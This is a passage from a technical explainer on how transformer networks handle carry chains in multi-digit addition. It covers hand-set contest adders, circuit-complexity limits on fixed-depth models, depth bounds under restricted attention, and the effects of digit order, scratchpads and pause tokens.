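A short window can still do well on random sums. Ziming Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, proposed weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 over three columns, in a model that uses short convolutions instead of attention. Liu expected 99.5 percent accuracy, with failures only on three carries in a row, which would pass the 99 percent threshold in the contest run by Papailiopoulos. The accuracy depends on which columns the window covers. If all three lie below the answer digit, only chains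 of length 3 or more cause errors, and about 99.7 percent of ten-digit sums come out right. If one of the three is the digit's own column, chains of length 2 also cause errors, and accuracy drops to about 96.4 percent, too low to pass the contest.

A network can also learn to use place value without being designed to. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a 422-parameter network (not a transformer) that learned to add 8-bit numbers. Its creator had expected it to need at least eight layers for the longest carries, but three were enough. The weights in its first layer doubled from one bit to the next, which converted the two inputs into a single number, and precision was not a problem with only eight bits.

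### Trading weight size for depth

Engineers have implemented the place-value rule on Loihi 2, an Intel chip whose units exchange spikes much as neurons do, and the rule's precision limit is easy to see there. In *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware*, von Seeler, Offenberg and colleagues (2025) programmed three binary adders on the chip. The adders are made of *threshold gates*, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value.

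The sequential adder is a ripple design with one step per bit. Each carry gate fires if at least two of its three inputs are 1. A second adder, DCTA2, computes every carry at once. For each column, a single gate sums the bits in that column and all lower ones, weighted 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and fires if the total is too large to fit in those columns.

DCTA3 adds a step to keep the weights small. It divides *n* bits into about √*n* groups and applies the DCTA2 rule within each. One gate tests whether the group generates a carry. Another, with a threshold lower by 1, tests whether the group would send out a carry if it received one. A group that generates a carry activates both gates, one that propagates a carry activates only the second, and one that kills a carry activates neither. The number of active gates is therefore 2, 1 or 0, like the sum of two bits, so the last step can apply the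 same place-value rule to the groups.

| 16-bit adder | Steps | Connections | Largest weight | Most bits on Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 17 | 110 | 2 | 62 |
| DCTA2 | 2 | 335 | 32,768 | 16 |
| DCTA3 | 3 | 303 | 8 | 42 |

At 16 bits, the extra step reduces the largest weight from 32,768 to 8. DCTA2 stops at 16 bits because the chip can't store its weights more precisely. The sequential adder has to delay its inputs until the carry arrives, and the longest delay on the chip is 62 steps. DCTA3's limit of 42 comes from how the implementation sets its thresholds. Von Seeler and colleagues estimate that with a separate threshold for each gate, it could handle 16 groups of 16 bits, or 256 bits. On the chip, the sequential adder's running time rose by about 1.1 microseconds per bit, while DCTA2's stayed constant.

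A transformer could use the same method. If one place-value layer in float32 covers 24 columns, a second could combine 24 such blocks to cover 576 columns, and a third would bring the total to 13,824. The network would need exact attention weights to cover that many, but even a much less precise version would cover far more columns than a single layer.

### Ten-digit adders with hand-set weights

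People have also set the weights of complete transformers by hand. Papailiopoulos's contest, the AdderBoard, ranks these "hand-coded" networks separately from trained ones. Entries must use self-attention and produce the answer one token at a time. They may not loop over digits or pass a carry variable outside the network, and the code that runs them must work for any other transformer. Contestants can choose the number format, including reversed digits, as long as it is fixed and doesn't give away the answer. By April 2026, the hand-coded entries had between 10 and 197 parameters, while the smallest trained one had 62.

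These counts depend heavily on each contest's rules. The AdderBoard counts repeated weights once and ignores fixed position encodings. A similar contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen weights and most other stored numbers.

A contestant known as alexlitz built a 36-parameter network that uses place value. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains the design. The network writes the leading digit first, so it has to resolve the longest chains in one forward pass. The prompt pads both numbers to ten digits, which puts the start token, the plus sign and the equals sign 11 positions apart.

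The first layer gives each digit its place value. A head with the ALiBi slope ln 10 attends to the special token in front of the number, and its weight on that token falls tenfold with every position. Ordinary softmax would break this pattern by forcing the weights to sum to 1, so the network uses softmax1, a variant that adds 1 to the denominator. The network also lowers the relevant scores by 30, which makes the exponentials so small (about 10⁻¹³ at most) that the denominator is almost exactly 1. Without this shift, the first two weights would be 1/2 and 1/11, which differ by a factor of 5.5 instead of 10.

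The first feed-forward block multiplies each digit by its scale. The scale is negative after the equals sign, so the network subtracts the digits it has already written. In the second layer, a head with equal attention weights averages all these products. The average is smaller than their sum by a factor that changes with each new token, so another head in the first layer supplies that factor, and the network applies it to the candidate digits too.

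The final feed-forward block compares the remainder with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, which represent the digits 0, 1, 2 and so on, and picks the digit whose value is nearest. For example, in 7650676663 + 0149460439 = 07800137102, the remainder after the network has written 0 and 7 is 8.00137102 in units of the next place. This is 0.4986 away from 8.5 and 0.5014 away from 7.5, so the network picks 8 by a margin of less than 0.003. At the last digit, the remainder is a whole number exactly halfway between two of these values, and the network has to round up.

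The running total needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision, which rules out float32 but fits in float64, consistent with the limits of 7 and 15 columns. On Hacker News (2026), alexlitz wrote that the 36-parameter version was impossible without float64. The parameter count also omits a lot, because the code, *TinyAdder*, excludes weights that simply copy a value and counts a value once even if it feeds several outputs. An earlier version had 95 non-zero weights. A later one reduces the count to 9, though this pushes the rules, according to its notes.

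### One adder, weight by weight

*MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, by N8python, lists every weight of a two-layer network for the same task, so readers can check the whole mechanism. The 343 parameters include those set to zero. The network runs in float32 and writes the units digit first. Its prompt has 24 tokens: a zero, the first number's ten digits in reverse, two zeros, the second number's ten digits in reverse and another zero.

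Each token becomes a vector of five numbers. The first is always 100, the second is the digit and the other three start at zero. The network divides each vector by its root mean square before using it, and the 100 keeps that divisor close to 44.7 whatever the digit.

The network rotates each query and key by one radian per position, so a head's attention score depends only on the distance *d* between them. The score is 362 cos(*d* + φ), where the query and key weights set the fixed angle φ. In the first layer, one head scores highest 23 positions back and the other 11 positions back. When the network is about to write a digit, those positions hold the two digits of the previous column. The first head's next-highest scores are 4 and 17 positions back, and each of those positions gets about 1/2,000 as much weight as the target.

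The two heads add their digits together in the third slot. The feed-forward block then subtracts the digit just written from the previous column's sum, clips the result to between 0 and 1, and puts it in the fourth slot. It does this with two units, the second of which also subtracts 1, and their output weights are +1 and −1. Their input weights are about −1,341 for the written digit and 60,353 for the sum, which both amount to a factor of 30 after allowing for the division by 44.7.

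The column sum and the written digit together determine the outgoing carry. The written digit equals the column sum plus the incoming carry, minus 10 if the column sends a carry out. The sum minus the written digit is therefore 9 or 10 if there is an outgoing carry, and 0 or −1 if there isn't.

In the second layer, the heads attend 22 and 10 positions back, to the current column's two digits. The feed-forward block adds the carry to their sum to get a total *T*. Its three units compute ReLU(*T*), ReLU(*T* − 9) and ReLU(*T* − 10), which are then added with weights 1, −10 and 10. The result is *T* if *T* is at most 9 and *T* − 10 otherwise, which is the answer digit *d*. Finally, the model's output weights give each candidate digit *k* a score of roughly 2*dk* − *k*², which is highest when *k* = *d*.

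For 5555 + 4445, the first five forward passes go as follows:

| Forward pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous column's sum | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current column's sum | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Digit written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No forward pass reads more than one column down. The network is a ripple adder that processes one column per output token instead of one per layer, so a ten-column chain is no harder than a single carry. N8python's self-test checks 8,192 random sums, but probably none of them contains a chain of length 5, so the weights are much better evidence that long chains work.

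Arch222, in *Addition Final*, fits a similar method into one layer, using four heads to read the current and previous columns. The AdderBoard lists the model at 31 parameters, while the repository lists it at 22. The model got all 100,000 test sums right.

| Hand-set network | Parameters | Layers | How it gets the carry | First digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lokimorty | 10 | 1 | "merged carry scalar" | not listed on the AdderBoard |
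| Arch222 | 31 or 22 | 1 | previous column | units |
| alexlitz | 36 | 2 | place value of the whole sum | leading digit |
| N8python | 343 | 2 | previous column | units |

Writing the units first removes the long chain from the problem, but it doesn't make these networks work at any length. Arch222's weights don't support numbers with more than ten digits. In N8python's network, an eleventh digit would misalign the columns with the fixed distances of 23, 22, 11 and 10, so the heads would add digits from different columns.

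## Checking a design against proved limits

One working set of weights is enough to prove that a design can add numbers up to some length, but proving that it can't requires a theorem that covers every possible setting of the weights. Complexity theorists have proved limits of this kind by treating a forward pass as a circuit. The general limits don't rule out carry chains of any length, but a design can still fail if its precision is too low or its attention heads attend to too little of the input.

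### Two classes of shallow circuits

AC0 circuits, like carry-lookahead, have constant depth and use NOT gates along with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. They must also have *polynomial size*, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*. Checking whether any of *n* bits is 1 is in AC0 because it takes a single OR gate. Razborov and Smolensky proved in 1987 that *majority*, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1, is not in AC0.

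TC0 also allows majority gates, which let a circuit count. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, list multiplication, division and sorting among the problems in TC0. Natural problems outside TC0 are harder to name. The usual candidate is finding the final order of five objects after a given list of *n* shuffles. A balanced tree can merge the shuffles in pairs, just as a prefix tree merges column states, so the problem is in NC1, the class for polynomial-size circuits with two-input gates and depth that grows with log *n*. It is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 if and only if the two classes differ.

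Nobody has proved that they do. He and colleagues listed the question as open in September 2026, and no proof either way appears to have been announced by early December. Such statements now need a date because AI systems have been settling old problems in the field. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes November proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1.

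### Where a forward pass falls

A circuit can simulate a transformer layer by layer. Attention is the difficult part because it sums values from all *n* positions, and the precision of those sums determines which gates the circuit needs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer with a constant number of bits per number can solve only problems in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that the bound is TC0 if the number of bits grows with log *n*.

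Fixed-precision and log-precision networks differ in how far they can count. Suppose a network adds up a long row of ones and rounds every partial sum to eight significant bits, as in bfloat16. The total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256, so the network gets the same total for 300 ones as for 3,000. In float32, the total stops at 16,777,216. Under log precision, the number of bits grows with the input length, so the format can always hold the count.

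Any real network has a fixed number format, so strictly speaking its precision is constant. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless treats float32 as log precision, on the grounds that 32 bits is comparable to the logarithm of an input length of about 100,000 tokens. In practice, a design check depends on whether the format can represent counts as large as the longest intended input requires.

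Both bounds are upper bounds, so everything the transformer computes lies in the class, but the class may contain problems that the transformer can't solve. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) obtains an exact match by adding *padding*, which means appending filler tokens to the input. The extra positions let the network do more work in parallel. With polynomially many fillers, constant precision gives exactly AC0 and log precision gives exactly TC0. This holds for softmax attention and for hard attention that averages over ties. It also holds for any width up to polynomial, as long as width times precision grows at least as fast as log *n*.

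Without padding, a layer compares at most about *n*² pairs of positions, while some AC0 circuits have *n*³ gates or more. Svete and colleagues therefore conjecture that unpadded transformers of modest size can't solve every problem in AC0. Addition doesn't need padding. The lookahead formula for the top carry has only *n* terms, and Feng and colleagues' adders work without padding.

### Addition is in the smaller class

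Two-number addition is in AC0 because of the lookahead formula, so neither bound prevents a fixed-depth transformer from resolving a carry chain of any length.

Multi-digit addition is in AC0, which is part of TC0, so a TC0 limit doesn't exclude it, and Feng and colleagues construct transformers that do it. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed-depth transformers are limited to TC0 or below, but it contradicts these results by giving multi-digit addition as an example of what they can't compute.

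Yuan and colleagues also argue that a smooth network can only approximate the jump in the correct answer when a column reaches the carry threshold, and that the errors multiply over successive carries. However, column sums are whole numbers, and the ReLU pair that detects a generate column is exact at every one of them, so there is no error to multiply. The objection is much stronger against place-value designs, where the gap between carrying and not carrying shrinks with every column.

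### The size of an adder at each precision

Feng and colleagues prove how wide a constant-depth transformer must be for three tasks. O(*n*²) means the width grows at most in proportion to *n*².

| Task | Log precision | Constant precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two *n*-digit numbers | constant width is enough | width O(*n*²) is enough |
| Add *k* numbers of up to *n* digits | constant width is enough | no polynomial width is enough |
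| Multiply two *n*-digit numbers | width O(*n*²) is enough | no polynomial width is enough |

The constant-precision adder has three layers. Each digit's token starts with a vector that has a separate slot for every column. In the first layer, the position that will write the next digit attends to all the digit tokens and gathers both numbers into one vector. The second layer's feed-forward block computes every column sum, carry and answer digit, using the lookahead formula for the carries. The third layer selects the digit for the current place. The lookahead formulas for all the carries together have 55 terms for ten columns, 5,050 for 100 and 500,500 for 1,000, so the width grows with *n*².

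This network uses overflow. In its number format, any result that is too large becomes the largest available number, *B*. Multiplying a sum of zeros and ones by *B* gives 0 if they are all zero and *B* otherwise, and dividing by *B* then gives an OR of any number of inputs. The attention layer relies on the same effect. Its softmax denominator also overflows to *B*, so every digit token gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/(2*n*), which the format would round to zero for long inputs.

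The network writes the leading digit first, so the theorem covers the hardest forward pass, the one that produces the leading 1 of 10000. However, the carry formula printed in the proof has the wrong threshold. In decimal, it lets a column pass on a carry if its sum is at least 8, when it should be at least 9, so 85 + 5 comes out as 190. The step-by-step recursion just above the formula has the right threshold, and the theorem holds with that correction.

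The log-precision adder has seven layers and constant width because it refers to columns by number. A column sends out a carry if the nearest generate column at or below it is higher than the nearest kill column. In ordinary notation, lower columns come later, so the causal mask hides them from a column's position and the network searches upwards instead. Each column records the nearest generate column and the nearest kill column at or above it. All the columns in a propagate run have the same two records. The answer position finds the lowest column with those records, and the column just below it determines the carry. In 5555 + 4445, the top three columns record neither kind, while the units column records itself as a generate column. The units column is just below the other three, so it determines their carry, which is 1.

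A column number up to 1,000 takes 10 bits, but the place-value design on column states needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 columns. The log-precision theorem therefore supports designs that look up a column but not designs that add up place values.

Neither theorem provides one set of weights that works at every length. In the first construction the vectors get wider as *n* grows, and in the second the numbers inside the network get larger. The theorems also don't show that training would find these weights.

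### Sums of many numbers

Adding many numbers is harder because it can be used to compute majority, which is whether more than half of a set of bits are 1. For example, adding 5 to the sum of nine bits gives at least 10 exactly when five or more of the bits are 1, so the tens digit gives the majority. For 99 bits, adding 50 makes the hundreds digit give the majority. Feng and colleagues use a version of this argument with two-digit numbers. Constant-depth, constant-precision transformers of polynomial width can compute only functions in AC0, which does not include majority, so they cannot produce the leading digit of every such sum.

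Multiplication can count bits too. The bits 1, 0, 1, written with zeros between them, become 10001. Multiplying this by 10101 gives 101020101, and the middle digit, 2, is the number of ones. Longer lists need wider gaps so that one count doesn't carry into the next.

Adding more than two numbers is harder than adding two because the column totals require counting, but the carries that follow are no harder. In 478 + 356 + 289, the columns add up to 9, 20 and 23. Keeping the last digit of each total gives 903, and moving the tens digits one place left gives 220. This leaves an ordinary sum of two numbers, 903 + 220 = 1123. Feng and colleagues use the same reduction in their log-precision adder. With more than ten numbers, they first group several columns together so that each group's overflow affects only the next group.

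More layers would also solve the problem. A network can add *k* numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 numbers. Each round needs only a constant number of layers, even at constant precision. In this case, depth has to grow with the number of operands unless precision grows instead.

### Testing the effect of precision

Feng and colleagues also trained transformers with three and five layers on random sums and products, in float32 and in bfloat16. Each network saw 51.2 million examples, and the reported score is the best of three runs. Two-number addition gave these results:

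| Digits in each number | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, float32 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Binary, bfloat16 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| Decimal, float32 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Decimal, bfloat16 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 94.1% |

The binary scores are better evidence about carries than the decimal scores, because half of all random binary columns propagate a carry and a quarter generate one. A 32-bit sum contains on average 24 × 1/4 × 1/256, or about 0.023, chains of length 8 or more. A model that failed on all of them would get about 2.3 percent of sums wrong. The float32 model got only 0.7 percent wrong, so it must have resolved most chains of that length. In decimal, a model that failed on every chain of length 4 or more would get only 0.13 percent of 32-digit sums wrong for that reason. The error rate was 0.8 percent, so the decimal scores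 don't show whether the model could handle any such chains.

The gap between the formats was much larger with three numbers to add. On the longest decimal sums, accuracy stayed above 90 percent in float32, but few answers were correct in bfloat16. Accuracy dropped similarly in multiplication, starting at three-digit numbers with three layers and at four-digit numbers with five layers.

Feng and colleagues present these results as support for their theorems, but the results match the theorems only loosely. The impossibility theorem applies only when the number of operands grows. Adding three numbers amounts to two ordinary additions in a row, which is still in AC0, so the theorem doesn't predict failure in that case. The networks were also trained in the same format they were tested in, so bfloat16 may have made the method harder to learn without making it impossible to represent.

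Another experiment compared Llama 3.1 8B in bfloat16 with a version whose weights were compressed to four bits. Accuracy on three-number sums fell by nearly 20 percent as the numbers got longer. This doesn't test the theorem either. Svete and colleagues point out that the constructions for TC0 need growing precision only in the values that pass through the network, so its weights can stay at low precision. The experiments are good evidence that low precision hurts arithmetic in practice, but they don't show where the boundary between AC0 and TC0 lies.

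### The carry among other machines

Prefix doubling can simulate any machine with a fixed set of states, but the number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the input length. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu and colleagues also ask which machines need only a constant number of layers.

The construction uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows how to break finite-state machines into simple parts, much as whole numbers factor into primes. A large class of machines, called *solvable*, needs only two kinds of part: counters that wrap around, such as one that tracks odd and even, and memory units that an instruction can overwrite. One transformer layer can imitate either kind. For a counter, attention averages over the inputs to get a count, and the feed-forward block takes the remainder. For a memory unit, a direct lookup is enough. The number of parts depends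 on the machine's number of states, so the depth doesn't grow with the length of the input, although the feed-forward blocks get wider.

Liu and colleagues prove that, unless TC0 = NC1, no constant-depth transformer with log precision and polynomial width can simulate a non-solvable machine at every length. The machine that tracks shuffles of five objects is one example.

The carry is a single memory unit, the flip-flop from the direct-lookup design. No column can *flip* the carry, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the machine contains no counter or, in algebraic terms, no nontrivial groups. If a column could flip the carry, the network would have to compute whether the number of flips was odd or even, and that problem, *parity*, is outside AC0.

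| Machine | What an instruction can do | Constant depth at constant precision | Constant depth at log precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | set, reset or leave alone | possible | possible |
| Parity | flip or leave alone | impossible | possible |
| Shuffles of five objects | reorder | impossible | impossible unless TC0 = NC1 |

He and colleagues measured how depth limits the hardest of these. They trained transformers on a restricted set of shuffles of five objects, with 60 possible arrangements, and supplied the correct running result at every position during training. Without writing out intermediate steps, a two-layer network could follow about 8 shuffles, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. On longer inputs, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

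He and colleagues call the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on a task its *ceiling*. A model that answers without a chain of thought can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. For two-number addition the ceiling is 100 percent, because an AC0 circuit can get every sum right. Written steps are therefore unnecessary in principle, but a trained model may still fall far short. He and colleagues also tested a 60-state machine whose ceiling is 100 percent because it is solvable. At 128 instructions, the networks scored only 25 percent. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting but did no better than chance on the rest.

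### Networks too small to number their positions

One result seems to contradict the first row of the table. Svete and colleagues cite work by Li and Cotterell, who characterised transformers with constant precision, constant width and no position encodings. These can recognise only the R-trivial languages, a small part of AC0. A machine for an R-trivial language can never return to a state it has left. The carry can go from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so such a transformer can't track it over inputs of unlimited length.

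The two results make different assumptions about width and position. To follow a carry, the network must find the most recent column that did not propagate, so it must distinguish earlier columns from later ones. Telling *n* positions apart takes log₂ *n* bits at each position. If neither width nor precision grows, the network eventually runs out of distinct labels. Feng and colleagues' constant-precision adder avoids this because its vectors have a slot for every column, so they get wider as the numbers get longer. Svete and colleagues state the general requirement as a minimum *volume*, which is width multiplied by precision.

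At practical lengths this requirement is easy to meet. A prompt with two 1,000-digit numbers has 2,002 tokens, and numbering them takes 11 bits. A vector of 256 eight-bit numbers has 2,048 bits. A designer should still check that the position encoding gives distant columns distinct labels, because an encoding can leave the spare bits unused.

### Where depth does limit the carry

All the positive results above assume that a head can attend to the whole input. Many models restrict attention to save computation, and for these models simple counting gives firm limits on depth. The bounds below come from original calculations.

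Suppose every head can look back at most *w* positions. After one layer, the vector at a position can depend only on tokens up to *w* places back. In the next layer it can read vectors that reach another *w* places back, so after *L* layers the reach is *L* × *w*. In an ordinary prompt for two *n*-digit numbers, the first digit of the first number is 2*n* + 1 places before the equals sign. The network therefore needs

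L × w ≥ 2n + 1.

With 12 layers and a window of 128, the reach is 1,536 positions, enough for numbers of up to 767 digits. With longer numbers, the network would give the same first token for two sums that differ only in a digit beyond its reach. If the numbers have *n* digits and the window is shorter than *n* + 1, the network also can't pair the two digits of a column in a single layer, so it must use layers to pass digits along before it can resolve any carries. One layer with unrestricted attention removes the limit on reach, because the answer position can then read any column directly.

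A different limit applies if each head reads only a few positions, chosen in advance by their distance. With *h* heads that read *r* positions each, a vector in one layer combines at most 1 + *hr* vectors from the layer below, counting its own. After *L* layers it depends on at most (1 + *hr*)ᴸ tokens. This is the fan-in bound for circuits again, and the answer position must depend on all 2*n* digits as well as its own token. For two 1,000-digit numbers, the minimum depths are:

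| Restriction on every layer | Layers needed at least |
|---|---|
| Window of 128 positions | 16 |
| Window of 512 positions | 4 |
| One head, one fixed position | 11 |
| Eight heads, one fixed position each | 4 |

Prefix doubling uses one fixed position per layer. With its pairing layer, it takes 11 layers for 1,000 columns, so a design restricted to a single fixed-position head can't use fewer.

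The bound doesn't apply to a head that selects its position by content. A direct-lookup head puts almost all its weight on one column, but it selects that column by comparing the scores of every column, so changing any score could change the selection. Someone checking a sparse-attention design therefore needs to know which positions each head can score, as well as how many it reads.

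## Digit order, written steps and repeated layers

The limits on depth apply to a single forward pass. A model can take more steps in sequence if it writes tokens and reads them back, or if it runs the same layers several times before writing anything. Either way, a carry can ripple through any number of columns without a separate layer for each.

### Writing the units digit first

If the model writes the answer from the units digit upwards, it has already written the digit below by the time it reaches a new column. When that lower column generates or kills a carry, its digit sum alone determines the carry into the new column. When it propagates, the written digit determines the carry, because a column that propagates passes on whatever carry it receives, and its written digit is 0 if it received one and 9 if it did not.

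The next column therefore receives a carry if the sum below is at least 10, or if that sum is 9 and the digit written there is 0. The model can ignore everything further down, because the written digit already reveals whether a carry came up from there. Here is the rule applied to two sums that differ only in their last digit:

| Digit to write | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands | Ten thousands |
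|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5555 + 4445:** sum below, digit below | none | 10, 0 | 9, 0 | 9, 0 | 9, 0 |
| Carry coming in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **5555 + 4444:** sum below, digit below | none | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| Carry coming in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit written | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Each forward pass needs at most five digits: two from the current column, two from the column below and the last one written. The required depth therefore doesn't depend on the length of the carry chain. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues construct a one-layer adder with only two attention heads. With vectors of length *d*, it handles numbers of up to 2^⌊(*d* − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, which is more than eight million digits for *d* = 64. They also trained a network of this shape on sums of up to five digits. Much as in the construction, one head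 attended mainly to the current column's two digits, and the other to the three digits that determine the carry.

This order takes no extra forward passes, since a five-digit answer takes five either way. The drawback is that the leading digit, usually the one a reader most wants, comes last, and software has to reverse the answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a six-layer network with 10.6 million parameters on three-digit addition to measure how much digit order matters in training. In ordinary notation, its accuracy levelled off at a little over 85 percent, even with 10,000 examples. With the answer's digits reversed, it went from failing to near-perfect accuracy somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Long chains can't explain all the errors in ordinary notation, since only about 9 percent of random three-digit sums contain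 a chain at all. The leading digit is also harder to learn because it depends on more of the input.

Reversing the digits of the answer can hurt a model that has already learned ordinary notation. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 Davinci, an early OpenAI language model, on 1,000 examples of each task. Reversing the answers raised its accuracy on addition from 34 to 80.9 percent but lowered it on subtraction from 84.8 to 66 percent. They suspect that the model had to unlearn the usual order.

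### When a written digit is wrong

Because the model now relies on its own output, one mistake can cause others. If it writes 9 instead of 0 in the tens column of 5555 + 4445, the rule gives no carry out of that column. The hundreds and thousands columns then become 9 too, and the answer is 9990. A wrong digit in a generate or kill column causes no further errors, because the digit sum alone determines the carry.

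That protection depends on how the network implements the rule. N8python's hand-set adder subtracts the written digit from the column sum and treats any positive difference as a carry. This works when the written digits are correct, but if a column sums to 5 and the network has written 3, the difference of 2 produces a false carry.

Lee and colleagues gave trained models the first two digits of a three-digit answer, with errors, and asked for the next digit. In one test they replaced both digits with random wrong ones, and in the other they changed only the second digit, by 1.

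| Accuracy on the next digit | Random wrong digits | Second digit off by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Units first | 81.3% | 90.5% |

The units-first model was never off by more than 1, so it always added the column correctly and only got the carry wrong. On uniformly random sums, a model that followed the rule exactly would fail about 5 percent of the first test and 7 percent of the second, but the observed rates were 19 and 10 percent. The model was probably using the written digit even in columns where it wasn't needed.

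The model using ordinary digit order did surprisingly badly on the first test. It had to write the units digit, which depends on only two input digits and no carry, but random errors further left caused it to get that digit wrong half the time.

### Writing out the carries

A *scratchpad* is a set of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. The model can write the carries there instead of inferring them from the digits, and the final answer can still be in ordinary notation. In the shorter of the two formats that Lee and colleagues tested, each step records a digit and a carry, starting from the units. For 5555 + 4445, the model would write "0, carry 1" four times and then 10000, taking the leading 1 from the last carry.

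The detailed format also copies out the digits still to be added and the partial answer at every step. More detail reduced the number of training examples needed for perfect three-digit addition, but made each example much longer:

| Format | Examples needed | Tokens per example | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | not reached with 10,000 | 13 | 5 |
| Units first | more than 4,000 | 15 | 6 |
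| Short scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 41 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 258 |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives about 60,000 training tokens for units-first output, 128,000 for the short scratchpad and 281,000 for the detailed one. After training, every written token still takes a forward pass, so the detailed format needs 43 times as many passes as units-first output to add the same two numbers. But it worked much better than units-first output for GPT-3 Davinci, bringing both addition and subtraction to 99.5 percent accuracy.

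The written steps don't necessarily show how the model gets its answer. Lee and colleagues trained some networks on scratchpads with random digits or carries but correct final answers. These networks needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy, so they must have learned to ignore the false steps. A six-layer network can compute three-digit sums without relying on written steps.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained networks to add four numbers, such as 811 + 856 + 239 + 313. Without a scratchpad, this took about 60,000 training iterations. Grouping the digits by place value reduced that to 10,000, and writing out the total for each place reduced it to 1,000. Even so, the networks did not learn the digits from units to leading digit, which is the order used in the usual method of addition.

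A model can also drop digits when it copies numbers into a scratchpad. A detailed-scratchpad model trained on numbers of up to three digits was given 8465 + 3541, which equals 12006. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351, added them correctly and answered 1197. When Lee and colleagues supplied every intermediate step, so that the model only had to copy out the result, it dropped a zero and wrote 1206. Neither mistake involved a carry, so an auditor who sees a wrong answer needs to check digit alignment before blaming the carry mechanism.

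### What written steps make possible

In theory, writing intermediate tokens, known as a *chain of thought*, lets a transformer compute far more than carries. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit of *T* gates if it writes *T* intermediate tokens, where *T* is at most polynomial in the input length. Its vectors need to grow only with the logarithm of the input length.

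The construction writes one gate's output at a time. The position encoding stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two inputs, the feed-forward block computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. The next forward pass can read that token in its first layer, however many gates came before it.

A ripple adder has about five gates per column, so this general method would write about 50 bits to add two ten-digit numbers. Writing the answer units-first takes far fewer steps, because each answer digit also serves as an intermediate step.

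Li and colleagues show that if the number of written steps *T* grows only with log *n*, a constant-precision model still can't solve any problem outside AC0. This is because a circuit could try every possible sequence of steps at once and keep the one the model would have written. For binary tokens and log₂ *n* steps, there are only *n* sequences to try, but with *n* steps there would be 2ⁿ, too many for a circuit of polynomial size.

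Adding two numbers doesn't require this extra power, because the problem is already in AC0. The extra power matters for tasks like tracking five objects through a list of shuffles. He and colleagues trained networks on this task. Those that wrote one step per shuffle succeeded at every length tested, up to 128, while those that wrote shorter chains failed. When the researchers erased the full chains at test time, accuracy fell to chance.

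### Pause tokens

*Pause tokens* are padding, such as a row of dots, that a model processes before answering. They look like a chain of thought with the content removed, but *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that they make computation wider without adding sequential steps.

Their construction gives each gate and each wire of a circuit its own pause token. One layer copies the gates' outputs onto the wires, and the next computes the following level of gates. A circuit ten levels deep therefore takes 20 layers, however many pause tokens are available. With enough of them, a constant-precision network could evaluate all the carry-lookahead gates in parallel. But a ripple network that handles chains of up to 30 columns still could not handle longer ones if a thousand dots were added after the prompt.

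The content of a pause token is known in advance, so the network can process all the pause tokens in one forward pass, which makes them much faster than written steps. A written digit is available only after the previous pass has finished, and it can provide new information to the next pass.

Pause tokens can still help a network learn. London and Kanade found that two-layer networks learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. This fits their theorem, because parity needs counting but doesn't need a long sequence of steps.

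He and colleagues prove that when filler replaces a chain of thought, the task's accuracy ceiling applies to the model again. For two-number addition that ceiling is 100 percent, so the result doesn't rule out perfect accuracy with filler. A model that has learned to depend on its written carries could still fail without them, and only a test would show whether it does.

### Repeating the layers

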